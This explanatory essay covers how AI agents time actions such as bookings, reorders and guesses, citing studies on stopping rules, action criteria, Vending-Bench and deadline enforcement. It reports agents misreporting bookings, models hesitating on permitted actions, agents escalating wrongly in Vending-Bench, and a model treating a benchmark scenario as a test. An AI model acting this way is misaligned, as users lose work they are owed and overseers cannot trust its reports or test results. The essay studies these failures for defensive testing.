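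Other studies use a task in which each pump of a balloon earns money until the balloon bursts. *CogBench* (2024) and *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) both include this task, but use it to measure how much risk a model takes. The number of pumps alone doesn't show whether the model stopped at a good time, because the best number depends on how likely the balloon is to burst.

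### Paying for more information

Waiting often lets an agent gather information before it acts. An agent can check a hotel's cancellation terms before booking, for example, but someone else might take the room in those few seconds. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studies this kind of choice, starting with a simple game. One of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The player can guess a box or first check whether a particular box contains the prize, and every check multiplies the final reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

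Suppose the chances for the three boxes are 60%, 30% and 10%. Guessing at once is worth 0.6. If γ is 0.9, the player can check the first box and, if it is empty, check the second, and will then know the location. This plan is worth 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9), or about 0.86, so checking is better. If γ is 0.5, any plan that begins with a check is worth at most 0.5, so the player should guess.

The paper's rule is to guess once the chance for one box exceeds γ, and otherwise to check the most likely box. The rule is exact for two boxes, but with three it occasionally leads to one check too many. For example, with the chances above and γ = 0.62, it leads to a check even though guessing is worth 0.6 and checking only 0.56.

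| Qwen3-8B in 100 games | Followed the best policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No probabilities, reasoning off | 11% | 0.441 |
| No probabilities, reasoning on | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities stated, reasoning off | 20% | 0.436 |
| Probabilities stated, reasoning on | 94% | 0.625 |

(The best policy, by the paper's rule, earned 0.649.)

The jump from 23% to 94% shows that even a small model can weigh a cost against a probability when the prompt contains both and the model has room to reason. In practice, the difficulty is getting those numbers. The 23% is not evidence that the model reasoned badly, because no player could have worked out the best policy without the probabilities.

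Ding, Tomlin and Durrett estimated how likely a model was to answer factual questions correctly by asking how confident it was and adjusting that figure using its past record. The model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points before the adjustment and 3 afterwards. The model could answer directly or search first, but searching reduced the reward by multiplying it by a factor γ, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.65. The model was right 22.6% of the time without searching and 57.8% with it, so for a typical question, searching gave a higher expected reward only if γ was above about 0.39.

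With the corrected estimates in its prompt, the model searched more when the penalty for searching was low and less when it was high. Its average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293, though both were higher than the rewards for always searching (0.213) and never searching (0.226). In a programming task, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning always ran a test before its first attempt, whatever the penalty for testing. A model trained with estimated probabilities varied its approach, but the gain was again small, from 0.259 to 0.268.

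A developer could treat the missing numbers in the bicycle sale the same way. An agent's own guess at m is probably unreliable, but the developer can use its logs to count the deadlines it has missed.

Models with search tools also tend to keep searching for too long when searches carry no penalty. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found an average of 0.620 searches per question where 0.364 would have been enough. That comparison uses hindsight, since it counts every search after the model first had the right answer as unnecessary. Some of the extra searches were probably sensible, because a model can't confirm that its answer is right.

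### Being right and being ready

In Eleusis, a card game about discovering a hidden rule, a player has to decide when a theory is good enough to announce. Louapre (2026), in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, had 12 models play up to 30 turns, with the score

(31 − turns taken) − 2 × wrong guesses.

If one more turn would settle the question, guessing now gains one point when the guess is right and loses two when it is wrong, so guessing is better than waiting only if the chance of being right is above two-thirds. A model whose 80% confidence was accurate would gain an average of 0.4 points by guessing. But when the models stated 80% confidence, they were often right only about 20% of the time, and at that rate a guess loses an average of 1.4 points.

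Most of the models guessed too readily, but GPT-5.2 at high effort waited too long. It made only 0.28 wrong guesses per game, which lost it about half a point, but it typically waited 3.5 turns after finding the right rule, which lost it 3.5 points. Its stated confidence was the most accurate of the 12 models, so a model can judge the evidence comparatively well and still lose points by requiring too much of it before guessing.

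Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates these two sources of error. Sensitivity is how well someone tells the cases that call for action from those that don't. The criterion is how much evidence they require before acting. If H is the share of due actions taken and FA the false-alarm rate,

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA)),

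where d′ is the sensitivity, c is the criterion, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). A positive c means the agent is reluctant to act.

The agent from the hotel example at the start, which made 80% of the due bookings and had a false-alarm rate of 10%, has a sensitivity (d′) of 2.12 and a criterion (c) of 0.22. An agent with rates of 90% and 20% has the same sensitivity but a criterion of −0.22. Both score 85% when the rate of due bookings made is averaged with the rate of correct waiting. But if 20 of 100 bookings are due, a missed booking costs €60 and a wrong one costs €420, the first agent loses up to €3,600 and the second up to €6,840. At those prices an agent should book only if it is at least 87.5% sure that the booking is due, so a criterion of zero isn't always best.

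*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) measured both quantities in 44 open models. In one example, from an existing test of when to call a tool, gemma-2-9b scored 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini scored 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it most of the time, including when it shouldn't have.

Their own test consists of 1,880 yes-or-no questions about physical situations, such as whether it is wise to use a humidifier in a very dry room. A rule calculates how much closer the action brings the situation to normal. If v is the distance from normal and the tool changes it by s, the evidence for acting is

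ΔU = |v| − |v + s|.

A very dry room has v = −2 and the humidifier adds 2, so ΔU is 2 and the answer is yes. In a dangerously wet room, with v = 3, the same humidifier gives −2 and the answer is no. The probability that a model answers yes is then fitted by the curve

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ΔU − τ))),

whose slope a measures sensitivity. The criterion is τ, the amount of evidence at which the model is equally likely to answer yes or no.

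Larger models in the same family were usually more sensitive, but size didn't determine the criterion. Two 24-billion-parameter versions of Mistral-Small had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10. Of the 21 models whose criterion the test could measure well, 18 were reluctant to act. For a few, this was mostly a preference for the word "no". Dong, Hu and colleagues detected this by reversing the question so that "no" meant acting, and 12 of the 16 models they checked this way were still reluctant to act.

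### Moving the criterion

Dong, Hu and colleagues then changed the criterion in two ways. The first, steering, adds a fixed direction to a model's internal activity while it runs. The second, distillation, trains the original model to imitate its steered copy, which makes the change permanent. For comparison, they also trained the same models on the correct answers.

| Model | Criterion before | Criterion after distillation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after distillation | Accuracy after training on correct answers |
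|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +2.33 | −2.11 | 60% | 64% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.88 | +0.86 | 65% | 70% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 12B | +2.17 | +0.30 | 59% | 61% | 83% |
| Mistral-Small 24B | +3.47 | +0.19 | 59% | 62% | 79% |

Distillation made all four models more likely to act but didn't significantly change their sensitivity. Accuracy rose by only a few points, because moving the criterion in this direction mostly replaces misses with false alarms. Training on the correct answers both raised sensitivity and moved the criterion, but the gain in sensitivity didn't carry over to other benchmarks.

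The shift in the criterion carried over to six outside benchmarks, where the distilled models became readier to act in every case that could be scored. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, rose by up to six points where a model had been too reluctant. Where a model had already been too eager, balanced accuracy usually fell or stayed about the same, and it fell by about ten points in one case with almost no misses left to correct. A developer therefore needs to know whether an agent is too reluctant or too eager before trying to correct it. In a related experiment, fifty labelled examples per benchmark were enough to choose the direction and strength of the correction well in nearly all cases. For yes-or-no answers, raising or lowering the probability of "yes" worked about as well as steering.

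A developer can't apply the criterion from one test to another, though. A model's criterion on the physical questions barely correlated with its criterion on three of four outside benchmarks. None of the questions offered the option of acting later, so a model that is reluctant to use a humidifier might still accept the first offer for a bicycle instead of waiting for a better one.

### One marshmallow now or two later

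In the Stanford marshmallow experiments, children could eat one treat immediately or wait for two. Two related studies from September 2026 (one presented at a conference in 2025) gave language models the same choice. The model could eat its marshmallow at any of 20 steps for one point, or wait until the end for two. At each step, the prompt stated how many minutes had passed, so the model didn't need a sense of time.

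Under the stopping rule, the model should always wait, because waiting has no penalty and the larger reward is certain. Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, tested one model, and Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, extended the experiment to eight models. Both studies varied whether agents could see what others had done, whether questioning themselves before deciding was required or optional, and what role they played. An agent could be a child, an adult or a senior, and could crave sweets or be indifferent to them.

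| | Manakina and colleagues | Bogdanov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Eight, including that one |
| Runs | 19,200 | 84,540 |
| Ate at the first step | 12.5% | 6.2% |
| Ate at any point | 24.1% | 17.6% |
| Odds of eating when alone, relative to seeing others | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Odds with forced self-questioning, relative to optional | 1.42 | 1.10 |
| Odds in the role of a child, relative to an adult | 66.3 | 8.65 |

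(The odds are for eating at a given step, among agents still waiting.)

In the study of Gemini alone, seeing other agents made early eating more likely, but this effect disappeared across all eight models in the larger study. The larger study probably includes the earlier Gemini runs, since both studies report 15 invalid runs and nearly the same number of early eaters for Gemini. If so, seeing other agents must have made early eating slightly less likely, on average, in the other seven models.

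Forced self-questioning modestly raised the odds of eating early in both studies. In the Gemini study, 25.8% of agents ate early when the questions were forced and 22.3% when they were optional. Manakina and colleagues suggest that the questions may draw attention to the temptation. Requiring a model to reconsider a settled decision at every step also gives it more chances to reverse that decision, which could matter for any agent that has to wait.

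Role-play explains most of the early eating. When the researchers removed both the age and the craving from the prompt, nearly all agents in both studies waited to the end. A model told that it is a child who craves sweets may be writing what such a child would do, especially since the original experiment is famous. The reasons the models gave also fit their roles. Agents playing children cited impulse or craving in 54% of their explanations, while agents playing seniors weighed costs and benefits in 64% of theirs. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that the differences between roles may reflect objectives suggested by the prompt rather than traits of the models.

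Role-play doesn't explain why some models waited so much better than others in the same roles. GPT-4o-mini accounted for only 15 of the 13,780 early decisions that the researchers classified, while DeepSeek-3.1 accounted for 3,350. Models may differ in how fully they adopt a role or in how well they keep to a goal despite it, and these experiments can't separate the two. A test that kept the same roles but sometimes made waiting the wrong choice would be more informative, because always waiting would no longer earn a perfect score.

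## What timing errors mean for deployed agents

A model loses one point for eating the marshmallow early. When an agent can spend money, the harm from a timing error depends largely on whether someone notices it and can still undo it.

| Error | In the hotel case | When someone is likely to notice | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | 18:00 passes without a booking | When the traveller asks about the room, perhaps days later | Pay the higher rate, if a room is left |
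| Late | The agent books at 18:20 | At once, from the higher price | Accept the extra €60 |
| Premature | The agent books before the employer approves the leave | When the confirmation or card charge arrives | Nothing, if the rate is non-refundable |
| Obsolete | The agent books again after a second email about the leave | When a second confirmation or charge arrives | Nothing, if the rate is non-refundable |

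Missed actions are the hardest timing errors to notice because they leave no record. A developer can find a premature or duplicate booking by reading the agent's log, but can find a missed one only by comparing the log with a separate list of what was due. Reviewing logs alone therefore makes an overcautious agent look better than it is.

An error can often be undone only for a limited time. If the hotel allowed free cancellation within 24 hours of booking, a traveller who saw Wednesday's premature booking that evening would lose nothing, but one who first saw it on Friday would lose €420. An agent gives the user the most time to reverse a purchase by reporting it immediately.

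The worst timing error depends on the task. At the hotel's prices, a wrong booking costs seven times as much as a missed hold. Renewing car insurance a week early costs almost nothing, but missing the renewal can leave someone driving uninsured. The same agent may therefore need to lean towards waiting when it books the hotel and towards acting when it renews the insurance.

### How errors add up

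Suppose an agent handles 20 deadlines a month and meets each one with a probability of 95%. If its errors are independent, the chance that it meets all 20 is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

An agent that has 20 deadlines a month and meets each with 95% reliability misses one a month on average. If misses are independent, it has a 36% chance of meeting every deadline in a given month. With 99% reliability, that chance rises to 82%. For a 95% chance, the agent would have to be 99.74% reliable, which allows about one miss in 390 deadlines.

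The risk of acting too early accumulates differently, because an agent can make this mistake every time it looks at a task. An agent that checks its inbox every hour between Wednesday morning and the approval on Friday afternoon has about 50 chances to book too early. Even if it does so at only 1% of those checks, the chance of a premature booking is 39%. Checking more often makes the agent less likely to miss the approval but gives it more chances to book too early.

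Timing errors often share a cause. In an extreme case, an agent with 20 deadlines a month misses all of them in 5% of months because of a single fault, such as a wrong clock. It has a 95% chance of a perfect month but still misses one deadline a month on average. Users would probably notice such a failure sooner than a single missed deadline, but it would do much more damage at once.

### A business that depends on deliveries

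One timing error can also lead to others. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day and ordered goods from suppliers by email. Each tool call moved the simulated clock forward five minutes to five hours, and the agent could also skip to the next morning. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, but ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

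In the usual failure, a supplier's confirmation gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had already arrived, although they could come later in the day. It told a helper agent to stock the machine. When the helper reported an error, the agent looked for the cause of a problem that didn't exist. It only needed to wait for the email announcing the delivery.

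In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, about 18 simulated days, the model also misread the rule for failure. It treated ten days without sales as the end of the business, so it closed the business. When the daily fee continued, it reported the charges to the FBI as a crime. By its own count, it still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money without sending anything. It wrote to the supplier every day and shortened the notice it gave before legal action from 30 days to one second. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave up, but recovered more than 800 messages later, when it noticed that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to stock the machine.

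Limited memory doesn't seem to explain these failures. Each agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens, but the day it reached this limit correlated only weakly (0.17) with the day its sales stopped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had the best average result, $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, though its worst run ended with $476.

These models are now old. In the successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, agents run the machine for a simulated year and are scored on their bank balance at the end. The company included late deliveries and suppliers that go out of business, based on its experience with real vending machines. The agents also have better tools for notes and reminders. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models to the results in late September.

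| Model | Developer | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,400 |

Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in November, according to the Chinese news report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026). Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times as much as the leading model.

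The balances don't show how many timing errors the agents made, because ordering too late and paying too much for stock both lower the balance. Andon Labs attributes the highest scores to good purchase prices and steady activity throughout the year. An agent that gave up after its first late delivery couldn't stay active that long, so the best models have probably overcome that failure, though they may still lose sales by ordering too late.

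### When approval may come too late

Suppose the traveller's assistant has to ask before it pays for anything. The employer approves the leave at 14:00 on Friday, and the assistant asks the traveller at 14:05 whether to book. By 17:50 the traveller has not answered. The booking takes four minutes, and the hotel stops holding the price at 18:00.

One reason to let the offer lapse is that silence isn't consent. The traveller may have changed their mind, or may be on a plane. At the hotel's prices, booking pays off only if the traveller is at least 87.5% likely to want the room, and models' estimates of their own certainty are often far too high. An agent that spent money without permission whenever an offer was about to end would also be a security risk, because a dishonest shop could make it buy things by displaying a countdown. Letting an offer lapse makes sense when the purchase is irreversible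 and the user can find something similar later. It is harder to defend when the lapse does lasting harm and the action is easy to reverse, as with a free appointment that the user could cancel the next day.

The traveller could instead agree on limits beforehand. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) argues that having a person approve every action "defeats much of the purpose of delegation". In its main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and may send the passport only to the consulate. Within those limits, it can book without asking again.

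Under such an agreement, the agent's authority comes from the user's earlier decision, and the approaching deadline doesn't add to it. But the limits may leave something out. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a contract requiring a flight and a hotel, without requiring their dates to match, would allow a useless trip. Limits agreed beforehand therefore suit routine purchases better than unusual ones.

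Often the agent can avoid the dilemma by asking earlier. If the traveller takes two hours to reply on average, and the chance of a reply is the same at every moment, the chance of an answer within t hours is

1 − e^(−t/2).

The latest safe start is 17:56, so the agent has an 85% chance of getting an answer in time if it asks at 14:05, and a 37% chance if it asks at 17:00. For a 95% chance, it must ask about six hours ahead, shortly before noon. But the employer doesn't approve the leave until 14:00, so the agent has to ask a conditional question, which it could have done on Wednesday: "If your leave comes through before the offer ends, may I pay €420?"

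An early approval can become outdated, so it should include a maximum price and an expiry time. Otherwise, a "yes" on Wednesday might be taken as permission to book the following Monday. Early questions also interrupt the user about purchases that may never happen, and someone who receives dozens of them may start approving them unread. Limits agreed beforehand are most useful when an offer appears at short notice, because the agent couldn't have asked about it earlier. If the agent has neither an early approval nor agreed limits, it should normally let the offer lapse and tell the user.

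A refundable booking is a good compromise only if the agent reliably cancels it when the traveller doesn't want the room. Suppose the hotel has a refundable rate of €450 for the three nights, and the traveller has agreed that the agent may make bookings it can cancel free of charge. If the traveller wants the room, this saves €30 compared with paying €480 later. If not, the agent has to cancel before another deadline. If there is an 80% chance that the traveller wants the room, the expected saving is €24. If the agent forgets to cancel with probability m, the expected loss is 0.2 × m × €450, or €90 × m. At the one-in-three miss rate that agents with Pro-Memory had in their simulated week, the expected loss is €30, which exceeds the €24 saving, so letting the offer lapse would be better. The refundable booking is worthwhile only if m is below about 27%.

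### What the surrounding software can enforce

A timer in the harness can lower m without any change to the model. It can start the agent an hour before the cancellation deadline, so that starting on time doesn't depend on the model. Half an hour later, a second timer can check whether the hotel has confirmed the cancellation and, if it hasn't, alert the traveller while there is still time to cancel. Supplying the date relation, showing the remaining time and sending reminders all leave the decision to the model, whereas the alert works even if the model doesn't act on them.

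Ordinary software can sometimes make the whole decision instead of the agent. *AutoVend* (2026) tested five agents on a business with 20 vending machines, where deliveries take time and every visit to a machine costs money. Four of the five did worse than a program that followed fixed inventory rules. A typical rule is to reorder when the remaining stock equals the sales expected during delivery plus a margin. If a machine sells seven cans a day and delivery takes four days, the reorder point is 28 cans plus the margin.

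Messages between agents can also carry deadlines. *Agent Transfer Protocol* (Qiu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each organization's server receives messages for its agents, much like a mail server, so the agents don't have to be online. A request includes the time it was sent and can include a time limit. The receiving server refuses requests that arrive after their deadlines, and the system marks queued requests as expired when their deadlines pass. An agent's subscription to another agent's updates also expires after one hour by default, unless the agent renews it.

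One test of the system used agents for a travel service, an airline and a hotel. After booking a flight, the travel agent went offline, and the airline sent a notice that the flight had been rescheduled. About six minutes later, the travel agent returned, read the notice, updated the itinerary and booked a room for the new arrival date. The travel agent succeeded in all ten runs, including five in which a new copy of it took over.

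In another test, the sending server kept retrying while the receiving server was unreachable. Every message arrived after outages of 30 and 240 seconds, but with an outage of 270 seconds, three or four of about 58 messages expired in each run. The sending server doubles the gap between attempts, so its last attempt within a message's five-minute limit comes after about 255 seconds. Once the receiving server was back, messages still had to wait for the next attempt. After the 240-second outage, this wait was up to 125 seconds, long enough to miss an offer with two minutes left. These experiments tested whether messages arrived, but did not test whether the servers enforced the deadlines in requests.

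Two of the protocol's rules could lead to timing errors. If a message expires, the sending agent doesn't find out unless it asked for an acknowledgement, so it may wait for an answer that will never come. And once a message is in the recipient's inbox, the server no longer checks its age when the agent fetches it. The travel agent needs this to read the airline's notice after six minutes offline, but an agent could also act on a notice that a later one has replaced. The harness would have to check for newer messages before the agent acts.

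Ciliberto and colleagues enforce deadlines more strictly, with a program called the Airlock that stands between the agent and its tools. Before each tool call, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the call keeps to the agreed limits. The Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. For a contract with deadline d, the condition that must hold at every time t while the contract is running is

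B and t ≤ d,

where B stands for the other limits, such as the budget.

Between the agent's calls, the Airlock checks the time itself. If waiting for another interval might leave too little time to close the contract by d, it ends the contract and carries out the agreed steps. In the family's case, it returns the €300 set aside as the travel agency's fee if the trip and visa aren't arranged within 30 days. The Airlock therefore applies a latest safe start for closing the contract, even if the agent forgets the deadline or doesn't cooperate. If the agent proves it has finished the job, the agency receives the fee without further approval from the family.

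The design also limits how old an agent's information can be. The situation may change while an agent prepares a proof, so each request specifies how many checks the Airlock can make before the request expires. The proof must cover every change that the contract's model of the world allows during that interval. But the limit is measured in checks rather than seconds, and the guarantee fails if the model omits something that can happen.

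Ciliberto and colleagues checked their proofs with the Lean proof assistant, but they didn't test whether agents can find the proofs they need in time. An agent that can't find them in time will let the hotel's offer lapse without breaking the contract. The Airlock can prevent forbidden actions and guarantee that closing begins by the deadline, but it can't make the agent take the useful action before then.

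Expiring permissions have a similar effect. The traveller could give the agent a virtual card with a €420 limit and access to work email, both expiring at 18:00 on Friday. If the agent still tried to book the room on Monday, it would be unable to. The card would also block a €480 booking at 18:20 on Friday, which the traveller might have wanted, so the expiry time should depend on how long the booking would still be useful as well as on when the price changes.

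### Testing an agent before deployment

A timing test should use the same harness, tools and prompts as the deployed agent, since these largely determine what the model knows about the time. It should also vary the time while changing as little else as possible. For the hotel booking, assuming that the traveller has already agreed to the price, a developer could write cases like these:

| Time and situation | Correct response |
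|---|---|
| Thursday 10:00, leave request under review | Wait |
| Friday 14:10, leave approved | Book |
| Friday 17:50, leave approved, server clock reads 15:50 UTC | Book immediately |
| Friday 17:58, leave approved, booking takes four minutes | Say that the booking will be late, and ask the hotel for more time |
| Friday 15:10, leave approved, trip cancelled at 15:00 | Don't book |
| Friday 16:00, room booked, second email about the leave arrives | Don't book again |
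| Monday 09:00, no record of what happened | Ask the traveller |

More test cases should leave open whether the traveller consents and make the traveller unreachable, and some should include a false countdown on a web page. The developer should report misses and false alarms separately and weigh each by the harm it causes. Ciliberto and colleagues similarly say that test results for their own system should include completed tasks as well as violations and rejected calls, so that a system that rejects everything can't pass.

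A test should check what the agent did, because an agent can say it has booked a room when it hasn't. In their travel experiment, Qiu and colleagues used records kept outside the agent to check, among other things, whether the itinerary matched the flight and whether the agent had processed the airline's notice only once. The second check would catch duplicate bookings.

Short test cases can miss failures like those in Vending-Bench, which developed over many steps, so at least some runs should last for simulated weeks and include late deliveries and long pauses. Others should use a real clock that keeps running while the model generates its output. Awareness of time can also help an agent pursue goals the user did not set, so the developer should look for well-timed actions that nobody asked for.

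It takes many test cases to show that an agent reliably meets deadlines. If an agent makes no errors in 100 independent cases, its true error rate could still be about 3%, which would give it only a 54% chance of meeting 20 deadlines in a row. A 95% chance of meeting all 20 requires 99.74% reliability. To show that level with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 1,170 cases without an error. Few developers will run that many for every task, which is another reason to have timers and alerts that catch the remaining errors.

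A model may also behave differently if it thinks it is being tested. 新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench 2, recalled details from the paper about it, and assumed that a supplier's closure was a set-up. An agent that suspects a deadline is fictional may handle it more or less carefully than a real one. Developers can check for this with a trial period in which the agent receives real messages and records what it would do and when, while a person does the actual work. They can then compare the agent's record with a record of what the person did, including actions that appear in only one.

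The developer should repeat the test whenever the model changes, because an upgrade can make an agent's timing worse, as the move from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 did on ContractBench.
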